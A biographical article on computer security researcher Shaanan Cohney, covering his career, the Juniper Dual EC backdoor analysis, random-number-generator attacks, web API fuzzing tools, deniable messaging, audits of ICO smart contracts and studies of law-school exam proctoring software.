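# Shaanan Cohney: computer security research, technology law and public views on AI

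## What did Shaanan Cohney study, and where has he worked?

Shaanan Cohney is a computer security researcher who also works on technology law and public policy. He has a doctorate in computer science and a Master in Law, both from the University of Pennsylvania, and has held short policy posts with a US senator and a US regulator. He spent about five years on the academic staff of the University of Melbourne, and since 1 August 2026 he has been an assistant professor of computer science at Tufts University, near Boston. The Tufts announcement, *Shaanan Cohney Joins the Department of Computer Science*, describes his subject as how real technical systems interact with legal and institutional constraints. He comments often in the Australian press and has co-written a few essays on AI.

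The websites of Tufts University and the University of Melbourne both listed Cohney for several months, because Tufts added him early and he stayed at Melbourne until the new job began. Tufts already had him on its faculty list in April 2026. In June, his Melbourne staff profile, *Dr Shaanan Cohney*, still gave his position as Senior Lecturer in Cyber Security, and a shorter Melbourne profile, *Shaanan Cohney*, added the post of Deputy Head of School (Academic) in the School of Computing and Information Systems.

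Cohney may have kept one Melbourne post after the move: a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), an Australian Research Council fellowship that pays for three years of independent research. The announcement refers to both the fellowship and the lectureship in the past tense, but Tufts University's current profile describes him as an assistant professor at Tufts "and an Australian Research Council DECRA Fellow at the University of Melbourne". The profile is probably the better guide, since it lists both posts as current, whereas the announcement mentions the fellowship only in passing while explaining where he came from. Neither Tufts page mentions a continuing lectureship or deputy headship, so both presumably ended when he left.

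Cohney's DECRA fellowship may well fund a project called "Safe & Sound: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies to Protect Young People Online". Melbourne's staff profile lists the project as a 2026 research grant, under a heading that covers the Australian Research Council and two medical research funders. Privacy technology fits the Council far better than the medical funders, and the year is plausible for a fellowship still running in August 2026. But Melbourne does not name the grant scheme, and the Council runs others besides the DECRA.

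### Degrees in science, music and law

Cohney earned a Bachelor of Science and a Diploma of Music from the University of Melbourne and its Conservatorium. He received both in 2014, according to his author profile on The Conversation, a news and commentary site that academics write for. He then moved to Philadelphia, where he earned a master's degree in computer and information science in 2016 and a PhD in 2020 from the University of Pennsylvania.

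Matthew Blaze and Nadia Heninger supervised Cohney's doctorate, according to the Pennsylvania library's record for his dissertation. The dissertation was about pseudorandom number generators, which nearly every secure system depends on. Encryption works only if outsiders cannot guess the key. Computers are predictable, so they take a small amount of real randomness, called the seed, and use an algorithm to stretch it into a long run of numbers that should look random to anyone who does not know the seed. The system makes its keys from those numbers, so an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys without breaking the encryption itself.

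Standards bodies publish approved designs for these generators, and certification schemes check products against them. Cohney (2019), in *Too Important to Leave to Chance*, developed practical attacks on three standardised designs. He argued that an adversary who can slip a flaw into a standard can compromise the products built on it, and that governments have the means to do this.

The dissertation is a fair example of applied cryptography, the study of how encryption and related techniques work or fail in products and networks that people use. Even if a design has been mathematically proved secure, applied cryptographers ask whether the manufacturer implemented it properly and who chose its constants.

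Melbourne's research database gives 2019 for the dissertation, while Tufts and The Conversation give 2020 for the PhD. The dates probably differ because universities often confer a degree some months after the candidate finishes the thesis.

Pennsylvania's law school launched the Master in Law in January 2014 as its first degree for people working outside the legal profession, according to Penn Carey Law's *One Decade and Over 200 Alumni Later*. About a third of its students are graduate students from elsewhere in the university. Cohney, a doctoral student in computer science, was one of them. The degree differs from the Master of Laws, an advanced degree mainly for people who have already studied law, and it is not a professional qualification. To practise in the United States, most lawyers first earn a Juris Doctor (JD), which normally takes three years of full-time study, and then pass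 a state bar examination.

Students take eight courses. The University of Pennsylvania's *Law, ML*, the catalogue entry for 2022–23, sets out the list:

- three compulsory foundations, in US law and legal methods, general business law, and the regulatory state;
- one further foundation course from a list that includes technology law, constitutional law and patent law;
- one course from the JD curriculum, outside the compulsory first-year subjects;
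- three electives, from either the JD or the Master in Law curriculum.

That catalogue came out two years after Cohney finished, so the details may have differed in his time. However, the University of Pennsylvania kept the same eight-course structure for students entering in 2026, which suggests the programme is fairly stable. According to both catalogues, the degree does not qualify graduates to sit a state bar examination or practise law, and American Bar Association rules prevent them from counting its courses towards a JD.

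Cohney has formal training in law, but not the training that qualifies someone as a lawyer. His biographies at Tufts, Melbourne and The Conversation list no JD and no admission to practise in the United States or Australia. He is more accurately described as a computer scientist who has studied how statutes and regulators work. That background is useful for judging whether software does what a contract or regulation assumes it does.

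He was already using the combination as a student. *2018-2019 Advances in Research*, a brochure from Pennsylvania's law school, lists him on a team with the contracts scholar David Hoffman that compared what cryptocurrency ventures promised investors with what their code did.

### Washington and Princeton

Cohney held both of his policy posts during his doctorate. In 2018 he was a Cybersecurity Fellow in the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and long-standing critic of government surveillance. The Conversation describes the role as cybersecurity adviser. Little else about it is public, and his institutional biographies don't link him to any particular bill, letter or inquiry.

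The following year he went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for antitrust (competition) law. According to Tufts, he was the first Geller Fellow at the Commission's Office of Policy Planning, and The Conversation says he worked on antitrust. The Roosevelt Institute's biography of Hannah Garden-Monheit, a later director of the office, gives some idea of its work. It says she led the development of the agency's competition and consumer protection policy, and its advocacy work. Policy planning is separate from bringing cases against companies, and nothing in the sources suggests that Cohney investigated or litigated.

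Tufts describes Cohney as having "substantial experience" in US technology policy. The Conversation lists each of his two fellowships as starting and ending within a single calendar year, so neither lasted more than twelve months. They gave him a close view of how a legislator's office and a regulator handle technical questions, but they don't show that he shaped any particular decision.

After his doctorate, Cohney became a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The Conversation dates the post to 2020–2021, but an unofficial copy of his homepage lists only 2020, perhaps because he left around the turn of the year. He kept a link with CITP after he left. The Conversation describes him as a research affiliate, and his author page in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online research magazine, lists CITP as a second affiliation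 beside his lectureship. His current Tufts profile does not mention Princeton, so the affiliation may have lapsed.

### Melbourne from 2021

Cohney returned to Melbourne as a lecturer in 2021. *Crypto-confusion*, a profile by the University of Melbourne's engineering faculty, says he had spent seven years at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and the US government, which is consistent with his leaving in 2014. The profile introduces him through his work on smart contracts, programs on a shared network that move cryptocurrency automatically when coded conditions are met.

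His promotion to senior lecturer probably came after the middle of 2024. The University of Melbourne's *Meet your teaching staff*, a course page for the second semester of that year, still listed him as a lecturer and one of the subject's coordinators. Course pages can be out of date, so this dating is rough. Tufts describes an Australian senior lecturer as broadly comparable to an associate professor in the United States. By that comparison, his new title is one rank lower than his old one, though ranks convert only loosely between the two systems.

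The projects on his Melbourne staff profile combine technical and policy work. In 2022 he had an internal grant to measure competition between digital platforms at internet scale, which seems to continue his antitrust work at the FTC. In 2025 he had two research contracts on fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it many altered inputs to expose faults. One was for Matter, a standard that lets smart home devices from different makers work together, and the other was for "Fuzzing-Enhanced Protocol Reverse Engineering".

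Reverse engineering means working out what a program does by examining the finished product, without its designers' documents. A protocol is the set of rules by which two programs exchange messages. If the maker has not published those rules, a researcher can record the messages, alter them, send them back and infer the rules from how the program responds. Security researchers rely on methods like this because companies seldom share their source code and a product's documentation may not match its behaviour.

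### The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

At Melbourne, Cohney also came into regular contact with people who work on AI ethics, through the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE). CAIDE began as a collaboration between the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology and Melbourne Law School, and the faculties of arts, education and medicine are also members. It started in March 2020, according to its report for the year Cohney returned (CAIDE, 2021). The centre brings together researchers in law, computing, philosophy and other fields to study the ethical, technical and legal problems of AI and digital technology, and it also teaches courses and advises on policy (University of Melbourne, *Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE)*).

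CAIDE operates on a modest scale. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists 13 public events, 26 peer-reviewed publications and 712 students, and announces funding for another five years. The centre's deputy directors include the philosopher Simon Coghlan, who has written about AI with Cohney.

Cohney's formal role at CAIDE is unclear. The university filed his short profile under the centre's "theme leaders", but the profile names no theme. CAIDE's *People*, the centre's staff list as of June 2026, names leaders for five research themes: the digital divide, law and legal institutions, health and wellbeing, interaction with machines, and education. Cohney does not appear anywhere on the list. He may have led a theme under an earlier arrangement, but no source identifies one.

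His activity at the centre is much better documented than his title. CAIDE's 2024 report lists his papers, prizes and talks. He spoke on AI ethics at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and on AI for librarians at Federation University in Australia. His talk at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio was about government-mandated backdoors in cryptography, which are deliberate weaknesses that give the authorities access. In October 2024, almost two years before he joined the staff at Tufts, he gave a talk there on improving computer science research on policy, and he repeated it at Columbia University the next month.

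The same report lists about two dozen media appearances by Cohney that year. Most were about cryptocurrency, scams, data breaches and age limits on social media. A minority covered AI, including interviews about doctored photographs, voice-cloning scams and AI tutors for children. Journalists seem to have gone to him mainly as a security expert who could explain the technology in the news, and his comments on AI came partly from that role.

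### Teaching and research awards

The University of Melbourne gave Cohney its Kelvin Medal for Teaching Excellence in 2023 and its Edward Brown Award in 2024, the same year his faculty named him Teacher of the Year. The Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia, which represents the region's university computing departments, gave him its Early Career Teaching Award. He has also spoken to other teachers about teaching methods, including in a talk at the University of New South Wales titled "80% Results, 5% Cost".

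Cohney shared a 2024 faculty award for mid-career researchers with his Melbourne colleagues Toby Murray and Van-Thuan Pham, for a project on testing the security of networked systems. Murray and Pham were also among his co-authors on a paper that won a prize that year at the International Conference on Software Engineering. Melbourne's staff profile lists the prize as "Best Paper", while CAIDE and Tufts both list it as a Distinguished Paper Award, which is more likely to be the official name. His earlier work in cryptography won a Best Paper Award at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the field's leading conferences, and the Pwnie Award for best cryptographic attack, an annual prize from the hacking community.

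## What did his security research find?

Cohney's early papers showed how attackers could predict the supposedly random numbers inside security products, including some products that had passed official checks. His later work at Melbourne is mostly defensive and includes tools for finding faults in websites and a design for private messaging. He co-wrote all of these papers, and on several someone else did most of the work.

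### The Juniper firewalls

In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls protect the edge of an organisation's network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect offices and remote staff over the public internet. Juniper warned that the code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN traffic, but gave few details.

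Ten researchers, including Cohney, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, set out to reconstruct what had happened. They presented the results at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in *A systematic analysis of the Juniper Dual EC incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) and gave a shorter account in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018). Cohney was listed as the fifth author. Matthew Green, another of the ten, gave much of the credit for the early discoveries to Stephen Checkoway and Ralf-Philipp Weinmann in a blog post, *On the Juniper backdoor*.

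A VPN device uses random numbers to make its secret keys. It also needs random numbers called nonces, which it sends openly to the other device to mark each session as unique. Juniper's firewalls used the same generator for both. This is safe only if nobody can work out the generator's internal state from the nonces, because anyone who knows that state can compute the secret numbers that follow.

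Juniper used a random number generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised. It works on an elliptic curve, a set of points that combine by fixed rules. Two of those points, P and Q, are public constants. At each step the generator multiplies P by its secret state *s* to get the next state, and multiplies Q by *s* to get its output.

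Anyone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can work out the generator's next state, because multiplying the output point *s*Q by *d* gives *s*P, which yields that state. The output omits a small part of the point, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Working out *d* from P and Q alone would mean breaking elliptic curve cryptography in general, which nobody is publicly known to have done. But whoever chooses Q can pick *d* first and calculate Q from it.

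Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Six years later the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC.

Juniper responded that its customers were safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q instead of the official one, and passed Dual EC's output through an older generator, X9.31, before using it. Checkoway and colleagues found that neither measure gave the protection Juniper described. A custom Q helps only if nobody knows the matching *d*, and Juniper has offered no evidence that this is the case.

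X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. Juniper's code used one shared counter for two tasks, and the first task left the counter past the point where the second was supposed to stop. The program therefore skipped X9.31 and released Dual EC's raw output. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in that routine but missed it until Willem Pinckaers, who was not one of the ten authors, pointed it out.

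Juniper introduced Dual EC in October 2008, with ScreenOS 6.2. The same release lengthened nonces from 20 bytes to 32, although the researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage to the longer nonces. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of output to recover the generator's state, so 20-byte nonces would have blocked the attack. ScreenOS 6.2 also began generating nonces in advance, often before it generated the secret key for the same connection. As a result, an eavesdropper who knew *d* could often decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone.

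In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced its Q with another point without authorisation, and updated the value that the software's self-test expected. This shifted the ability to decrypt the traffic from anyone who knew *d* for Juniper's point to anyone who knew *d* for the new point. Juniper unknowingly shipped the new point in official releases until December 2015. The generator's output still looked random, so ordinary testing could not reveal the swap. Someone also added a hidden password that gave administrator access, apparently in a separate change.

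To check that they could exploit the weakness in practice, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q for which they knew *d*. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from a recording of that connection alone. Some customers were better protected. A strong shared password, for example, would have kept an eavesdropper out under the older of the two key-exchange protocols that ScreenOS supported.

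The team reverse engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions released over nearly a decade, a method Cohney later applied to exam software. By comparing versions, they could establish what the code did and roughly when it changed, but not who made the 2012 change or whether the intruder ever read anyone's traffic. They also could not tell why Juniper adopted Dual EC, how it generated its original Q, or whether anybody knew the matching *d*.

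As far as the authors knew, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* treats those changes as more consequential than the intrusion. Juniper's internal records might explain the changes, but by 2018 the company had not supplied further details, despite public questions to its chief security officer and a congressional hearing.

The incident is relevant to a long-running dispute over "exceptional access", the idea that technology companies should build in a way for investigators with a court order to read encrypted messages. Critics usually worry that someone will steal the government's key, but the intruder at Juniper did not need to steal one. Whatever Juniper intended, Dual EC worked like a lock with a master key, and the intruder changed the lock to fit a new key. Cohney and his co-authors argued that anyone proposing an exceptional access system should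 have to show that nobody could subvert it in this way. That is reasonable, although one incident cannot prove that every such system would fail.

Cohney's Best Paper Award from CCS was probably for the Juniper paper. He had papers at the conference in 2016 and 2018, but the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the conference's proceedings, later chose this one for the research highlights in its magazine.

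### Older generators and the Pwnie Award

X9.31, which Juniper had meant to use as a safeguard, dates from 1985 and produces its output from timestamps and a secret key. Researchers had known since 1998 that the output was secure only while the key stayed secret. But Cohney, Green and Heninger pointed out in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (2018) that neither the main US certification standard nor NIST's later descriptions told manufacturers how to generate that key.

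Some manufacturers wrote a fixed key into their software, where anyone who examined a copy could find it. The three researchers reviewed public certification documents for hundreds of products and found twelve with such a key. They showed they could decrypt traffic from one of them, an older version of Fortinet's FortiGate VPN gateway, and their internet scans found vulnerable devices still in use.

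Certification had also failed at Juniper, where an accredited laboratory approved ScreenOS as a product that used X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Two of the three standardised designs that Cohney attacked in his dissertation probably came from these two studies. The third was probably CTR_DRBG, the subject of *Pseudorandom Black Swans*, a 2020 paper listed among his publications on CSAuthors, a bibliographic database.

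The Pwnie Award for best cryptographic attack was probably for DROWN, a 2016 paper by a large team, although CSAuthors does not list it among Cohney's papers. Many servers still accepted SSLv2, an encryption protocol from the 1990s, long after better ones had replaced it. The team found that an attacker could exploit a server's support for SSLv2 to decrypt modern connections that relied on the same key, even those to a different server.

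### Finding data that websites should not send

At Melbourne, Cohney helped develop tools that find faults in websites before attackers exploit them. *EDEFuzz*, a 2024 paper by Pan, Cohney and colleagues, describes one of these tools. It won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at the International Conference on Software Engineering, according to the conference programme.

Most of the credit belongs to Lianglu Pan, whose doctorate Cohney supervised with the other two authors, Murray and Pham. According to Pan's thesis, *Advancing Practical Automated Security Testing for Web Applications* (2025), Pan designed and built the software, ran the experiments and did more than half of the work. The co-authors contributed suggestions, feedback and revisions.

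When a web page needs information, the browser requests it from a server through an application programming interface (API), a set of agreed requests and replies. Servers often send more than the page displays. Most visitors never notice the extra data, but anyone can read it with their browser's developer tools. Security specialists call this excessive data exposure, and the Open Web Application Security Project ranked it third among API security risks in 2019. Automated tools had struggled to find it because it doesn't cause a crash and the page looks normal.

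EDEFuzz deletes pieces of the server's reply and checks whether the page changes. Suppose a gym's website displays "Yoga, 6 pm, places available", but the server sends the class name, the time, the exact number of places left and the instructor's home address. EDEFuzz reloads the page several times, each time with one item missing. The page changes when the time is missing, which shows that the page uses it. Removing the address has no effect, so EDEFuzz flags the address and a person decides whether it is sensitive.

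EDEFuzz would probably miss the leak of the number of places. The page tells visitors only that places are available, but the server sends the exact number. Deleting that number would probably change the page, so EDEFuzz would classify it as necessary. Pan acknowledges this limit and suggests altering values as well as deleting them.

EDEFuzz alters the website's reply, whereas most fuzzing tools alter the request, and it treats an unchanged page as the warning sign instead of a crash. It runs its tests on a recorded copy of the exchange to avoid sending thousands of requests to the real website.

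The team measured accuracy on eight Australian websites that they knew well enough to check by hand. EDEFuzz flagged 9,288 items as unused, and 9,163 of them (98.65%) were. The team classed 134 of those unused items, about 1.5%, as sensitive, and these came from four of the eight sites. The 98.65% figure therefore measures how accurately EDEFuzz identifies unused data, which is much easier than identifying a dangerous leak. It also doesn't account for anything the tool missed.

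For a broader test, the team started with the 200 most popular websites, as ranked by the web analytics company Alexa. Sixty-nine were suitable, and EDEFuzz worked on 53 of those. Nearly all the failures involved sites whose pages or requests vary randomly between visits. Only one of the 53 leaked sensitive data, on a page for downloading device drivers that exposed employees' names and hardware identifiers. Pan suggests that popular sites may be safer because more people test them. But the team examined just one prominent API on each site, so leaks could well have existed elsewhere.

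The researchers found five leaks serious enough to report to the organisations responsible. In one, a delivery company's tracking page constantly sent the driver's exact location to waiting customers, although it displayed the location only to the next customer in the queue. In another, a widely used learning management system let students see every subject their classmates had enrolled in. All five organisations acknowledged the reports, and two had fixed the problem by the time the team submitted the paper.

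Pan later tested whether EDEFuzz saves people time. Twenty students with a background in security or software testing looked for unused data in two specially built web applications, once with the tool's results and once without. They took an average of 5.7 minutes with the results and 7.9 minutes without, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Some participants checked everything by hand even when they had the results, so the study may understate the benefit.

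EDEFuzz may already have a better successor. *Mockingbird* reports higher accuracy and nearly 20 times the speed of the previous state of the art, which is presumably EDEFuzz. The team measured both on eight open-source projects it had assembled itself, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The same four Melbourne researchers, again led by Pan, continued the work in a 2025 paper on Trailblazer, a tool that looks for requests that crash a server. Most such tools need a machine-readable description of the requests the server accepts, but only 23 of the 68 content management systems they surveyed supplied one. Trailblazer instead records the traffic while a person uses the website, infers a description from it and generates tests.

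In trials on five web applications, Trailblazer found 12 previously unknown bugs that caused crashes. Developers had fixed six of them and confirmed another four by the time Pan completed the thesis. The results suggest that Trailblazer works best alongside existing tools. On Directus, the established tool Schemathesis found 14 bugs and Trailblazer found three. On Strapi, Trailblazer found four and Schemathesis found two. Trailblazer also reached Strapi functions that the official description left out.

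### Private messages that people can later prove

Cohney has also studied whether private conversations should leave evidence behind. Messaging apps such as Signal aim to be deniable, which means the recipient can be sure who wrote a message but cannot prove it to anyone else. They do this by making it easy to forge a convincing transcript, so a real transcript doesn't prove who wrote the messages.

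Sometimes, however, both people in a conversation want proof of what they wrote. Two friends might need their chat as an alibi, or a journalist and a source might agree years later to show that an interview was genuine. Wang, Cohney and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol for such cases called NOTRY (Not-on-the-Record-Yet). It keeps a conversation deniable unless both participants act together to prove its contents.

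NOTRY builds on an older technique for making proofs that convince only one chosen person. Suppose Alice sends Bob a proof that either she wrote a message or the maker of the proof knows Bob's private key. Bob knows that he did not make the proof and that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that Alice wrote the message. Outsiders cannot draw the same conclusion, because Bob could have used his key to forge the proof.

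The proof includes a new element, a hidden value. Its maker can construct this value in one way for a genuine proof or in another for a forgery, but not both ways at once. Revealing the method later shows whether the proof was genuine. During a conversation, Alice and Bob each hold half of the secret needed to do this, so neither can prove alone what the other said.

NOTRY needs about eight times as much computation and communication as Signal's standard protocol when two devices agree on keys, but the exchange still takes just over a millisecond on a modern computer. A harder practical problem is that NOTRY depends on an authentic log of the encrypted messages. Without one, two people who need an alibi could invent a conversation afterwards and vouch for it together. Wang and colleagues did not try to design such a log.

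The demand for NOTRY also depends on what courts and the public accept as evidence. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, a 2025 position paper that combines technical and legal analysis, argues that messaging systems should either offer deniability that works in practice or stop claiming it. If a court would accept ordinary screenshots, the two friends would have little need for a cryptographic proof of their alibi, and cryptographic deniability would do little to help someone disown a message.

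## How has he tested technology against legal and institutional promises?

In much of his work on law and technology, Cohney and his co-authors examine software to see whether it does what a seller or institution has promised, such as limit new tokens or keep an exam secure. The work draws on both of his graduate degrees because it usually involves comparing a contract, policy or investor document with the code.

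### What cryptocurrency ventures promised investors

The first major example was a project on cryptocurrency ventures that he joined as a doctoral student. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) studied initial coin offerings (ICOs), a way of raising money that boomed in 2017. Cohney was the only one of the four authors from an engineering school, so he probably led the technical side, although ten research assistants also worked on the project.

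In an initial coin offering (ICO), a venture sells digital tokens to pay for a network that it usually has not built yet. Cohney and his co-authors compare this to a soda company that funds its first vending machines by selling the tokens the machines will accept. Buyers normally own no part of the company. Their tokens gain value only if people want the soda and the company does not issue too many more tokens. In 2017, 453 ICOs raised an estimated $6.58 billion, and 684 more raised $17.47 billion in the first half of 2018.

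Buyers had few established legal means of making promoters keep their promises. Enthusiasts saw little need for legal remedies, because smart contracts could enforce the promises automatically. If the code caps the supply at a million tokens, buyers don't have to trust the promoter not to create more.

The team compared the code of the 50 ICOs that raised the most money in 2017 with their contracts, white papers and other disclosures. They looked for limits on supply, because a promoter who can issue tokens freely can dilute everyone else's share. Someone with 10,000 of a million tokens holds 1% of the supply, but only 0.5% after the promoter issues another million. They also looked for vesting rules, which stop founders from selling their own tokens until a set date and so give them a reason to finish the project. They also checked whether promoters could rewrite the contract after the sale,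 and whether those promoters had told buyers this.

*Coin Operated Capitalism Appendix C* (2019) lists these promises, including one that a pool equal to 10% of the tokens issued in the fundraiser would vest over four years. To test a promise like that, the auditors had to check whether the code would block an early transfer.

Many of the 50 ventures never promised to protect buyers from self-dealing by insiders, and some that did left the protection out of their code. A "significant fraction" also kept the power to change the rules through undisclosed code, even though people in this market prided themselves on removing the need to trust anyone.

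Code can replace legal protection only if promoters write the protection into it and somebody checks that it is there. Cohney and colleagues found that promoters often left the protections out, and that the market did not vet contracts for them. They concluded that "no one reads smart contracts", but they also gave examples of designs in which code could do a contract's job. They argued that how much the mismatches between promises and code matter depends on who buys tokens and why. For example, a speculator who plans to resell within a week has little reason to care about a four-year vesting schedule.

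The study is good evidence that the 2017 market had not made legal protection unnecessary. It is weaker evidence of what code could achieve if buyers or regulators insisted on audits. In a favourable review, *Understanding ICOs*, Omarova (2019) noted that the article did not claim to settle the larger question of law's role in an automated world. Founders could also honour a vesting schedule by not selling, even if the code did not force them to, so a mismatch between promise and code does not prove that anyone broke a promise.

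### Exam software on students' own computers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Cohney turned to software that people could not easily refuse to use. *Virtual Classrooms and Real Harms* (2021), which he wrote with six co-authors, examined the risks US universities took on as they rushed to adopt remote teaching technology. It found that many proctoring platforms fell short of robust security standards, according to *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to exam software. *COVID Down Under*, which CSAuthors lists as a 2022 preprint, examined Australia's pandemic apps and where they went wrong.

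His most detailed study of this kind examined remote proctoring software, which monitors exam-takers through their own computers. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg et al., 2022) analysed the products that US law schools and state bar authorities used. Ben Burgess of Princeton was the first author and Cohney the last. The researchers chose law partly for its high stakes. A single final exam usually decides at least 85% of the grade in a law course, and a finding of cheating can permanently keep a graduate out of the profession.

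To choose which exam software to study, the team searched the websites of the top 180 law schools and contacted administrators, and did the same for every state bar exam. Examplify was used by 99 schools, Exam4 by 52 and Electronic Blue Book by 13. Only one school used ILG Exam360, but the team included it because bar exams used it. Together the four products covered every remote state bar exam and 93% of the law schools whose software was known.

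They then asked three questions about each product:

- Does it provide the exam security it promises?
- How much privacy and security do students give up in return?
- Do its checks treat all exam-takers fairly?

The researchers reverse engineered all four programs, inspecting the code, watching what each program did while it ran, and testing how it communicated over the network. They did not test the vendors' servers, for legal and ethical reasons, and they did not examine the Mac versions.

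The team found that students could get round all the exam software's anti-cheating measures. A law student with some programming experience could exploit most of the weaknesses they described, and a few required no programming experience. The software is vulnerable because the student controls the computer, whereas the institution can control it in an exam hall. Vendors can make cheating slower and harder, but a student with enough time and skill can still defeat the software. The study did not measure how many students cheated, so the products may still deter casual attempts.

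Some of the security depended on the school. Examplify and Exam360 always encrypted the connection that delivered the exam. Electronic Blue Book let each school decide, and several had not turned encryption on. The school that supplied the team's copy of Exam4 had not turned it on either. The exam files were encrypted separately, but these schools did not use the second layer of protection available to them.

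All four products needed privileged access to the computer, which lets a program see or change far more than an ordinary application can. Examplify installed a background service that kept running after the student closed the program. The service recorded which applications were open, including before the exam, and Examplify later uploaded that record to the vendor. The services in Exam4 and Exam360 stopped when the exam ended normally. Only Exam360 took screenshots, and none of the four captured students' web traffic.

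The vendors' privacy policies did not explain this clearly. Exam4's policy stated that the program accessed no data except what the student created by taking the exam, but also that it monitored what the student did during the exam and kept an encrypted log. Burgess and colleagues point out that these statements cannot both be true. Students were not allowed to reverse engineer the software to check, and even a student who fully understood it could refuse only by giving up the exam. Burgess and colleagues therefore argue that clicking "accept" did not amount to meaningful consent.

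They also released a tool that automates part of the analysis for other researchers. It largely reproduced their manual findings but raised one false alarm about a camera or microphone in Electronic Blue Book, because its search for device makers' names matched text in the program's large English dictionary.

### Face recognition and fairness

Only Examplify, of the four, relied on automated face recognition. It compared the student's face with a stored photograph before the exam and, if the institution chose, again at intervals during it. Exam360 also offered face recognition, but a human proctor made the final check. The other two did not use the camera.

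The team discovered that Examplify used face-api.js, a package whose trained models anyone can download. They therefore tested the same models on four large collections of photographs, alongside four research systems published between 2015 and 2019. One collection contained photographs of prisoners who had no chance to consent to research. The team consulted an independent ethicist and went ahead because they judged that the work could help people whom powerful organisations require to use the software.

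A face recognition system can fail to recognise the right person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong person (a false match). Averaged over the four collections, face-api.js failed to recognise the right person in 11.47% of comparisons. The table gives its false non-match rates by collection and race label. The team did not break down the results for Multi-PIE because it included too few people from some groups.

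| Photo collection | Everyone | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Multi-PIE | 9.2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| LFWA+ | 22% | 23% | 22% | 18% | – | 21% |
| VGGFace2 | 14% | 20% | 13% | 14% | – | 11% |

On MORPH-II, face-api.js rarely rejected the right person, but it accepted the wrong one in 21% of comparisons. On VGGFace2, it accepted the wrong person only 0.42% of the time, but rejected the right one far more often. The other systems faced a similar trade-off. VGG-Face rejected the right person no more than 4.1% of the time on any collection, but it accepted the wrong one in 42% to 83% of comparisons, so it would do little to stop a hired substitute.

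The evidence of racial bias is less consistent than the evidence of poor accuracy. On VGGFace2, face-api.js failed to recognise Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. On LFWA+ the gap was one percentage point, which could be chance, and on MORPH-II white people had the higher error rate. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the system may disadvantage some minority students in some conditions, which is a fair reading of these figures. They also argue that a bias in minority students' favour would do harm, because people who already doubt these students' ability could say the software was more lenient with them.

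These figures describe race labels, not skin tone. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy follows skin tone more closely, but their largest collections recorded only race. Hutchinson and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that proctoring software wrongly flags students with darker skin more often. That overstates the finding, since the original researchers tested photographs, not students in exams. A study by Yoder-Himes and colleagues, which Hutchinson's team also cites, supports the claim better. They followed 357 students in four courses and found that proctoring software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often.

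Conditions during an exam cause further errors. Examplify photographs students without warning, so they may be looking away or sitting in poor light. In the tests, face-api.js worked fairly well until people turned their heads by more than 60 degrees. At 75 degrees, it failed to recognise them in 32% of comparisons in one direction and 42% in the other. In one of the worst lighting conditions, it failed in 17% of comparisons.

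A student who fails the first check may be unable to start the exam. A later failure sends the exam to a human reviewer, who may already suspect the student because the software flagged the exam. The researchers had no records from real exams, so they could not measure how often either happened.

### Recommendations and what has changed since

Burgess and colleagues mainly recommend assessments in which cheating brings little advantage, such as projects and open-book essays. Where that is impossible, they recommend letting students choose a computer supplied by the institution or a paper exam with a live proctor. They also want schools to help students uninstall the software afterwards. They advise against face recognition, but say that any institution that must use it should have several reviewers from different backgrounds check the flags. They say vendors should train their models on racially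 balanced data and test accuracy separately for each group.

Cohney had already argued for some of this in *Unis are using artificial intelligence to keep students sitting exams honest* (Coghlan, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), an article he co-wrote for The Conversation. It called on universities to tell students how the technology works and what can happen to their data. Like the later paper, it treated a real alternative, such as an in-person exam, as essential to consent.

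The researchers told the vendors about the vulnerabilities and suggested fixes. Their paper reports no reply.

The error rates describe particular models, which vendors can replace with a software update, so applying them to current products would require new tests. Some companies have also changed how they use AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes one that stopped offering proctoring by AI alone and switched to combining AI with human proctors. This is closer to what Burgess and colleagues recommended, but human reviewers may still trust the AI's flags too much.

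The advice about open-book essays has held up less well. It assumed that students with unrestricted access to resources would gain little by cheating, but a chatbot can now write much of the essay. Hutchinson and colleagues expect language models to push institutions towards more advanced proctoring. Chatbots don't strengthen the case for face recognition in the same way, because confirming who is sitting at the computer doesn't show who wrote the answer.

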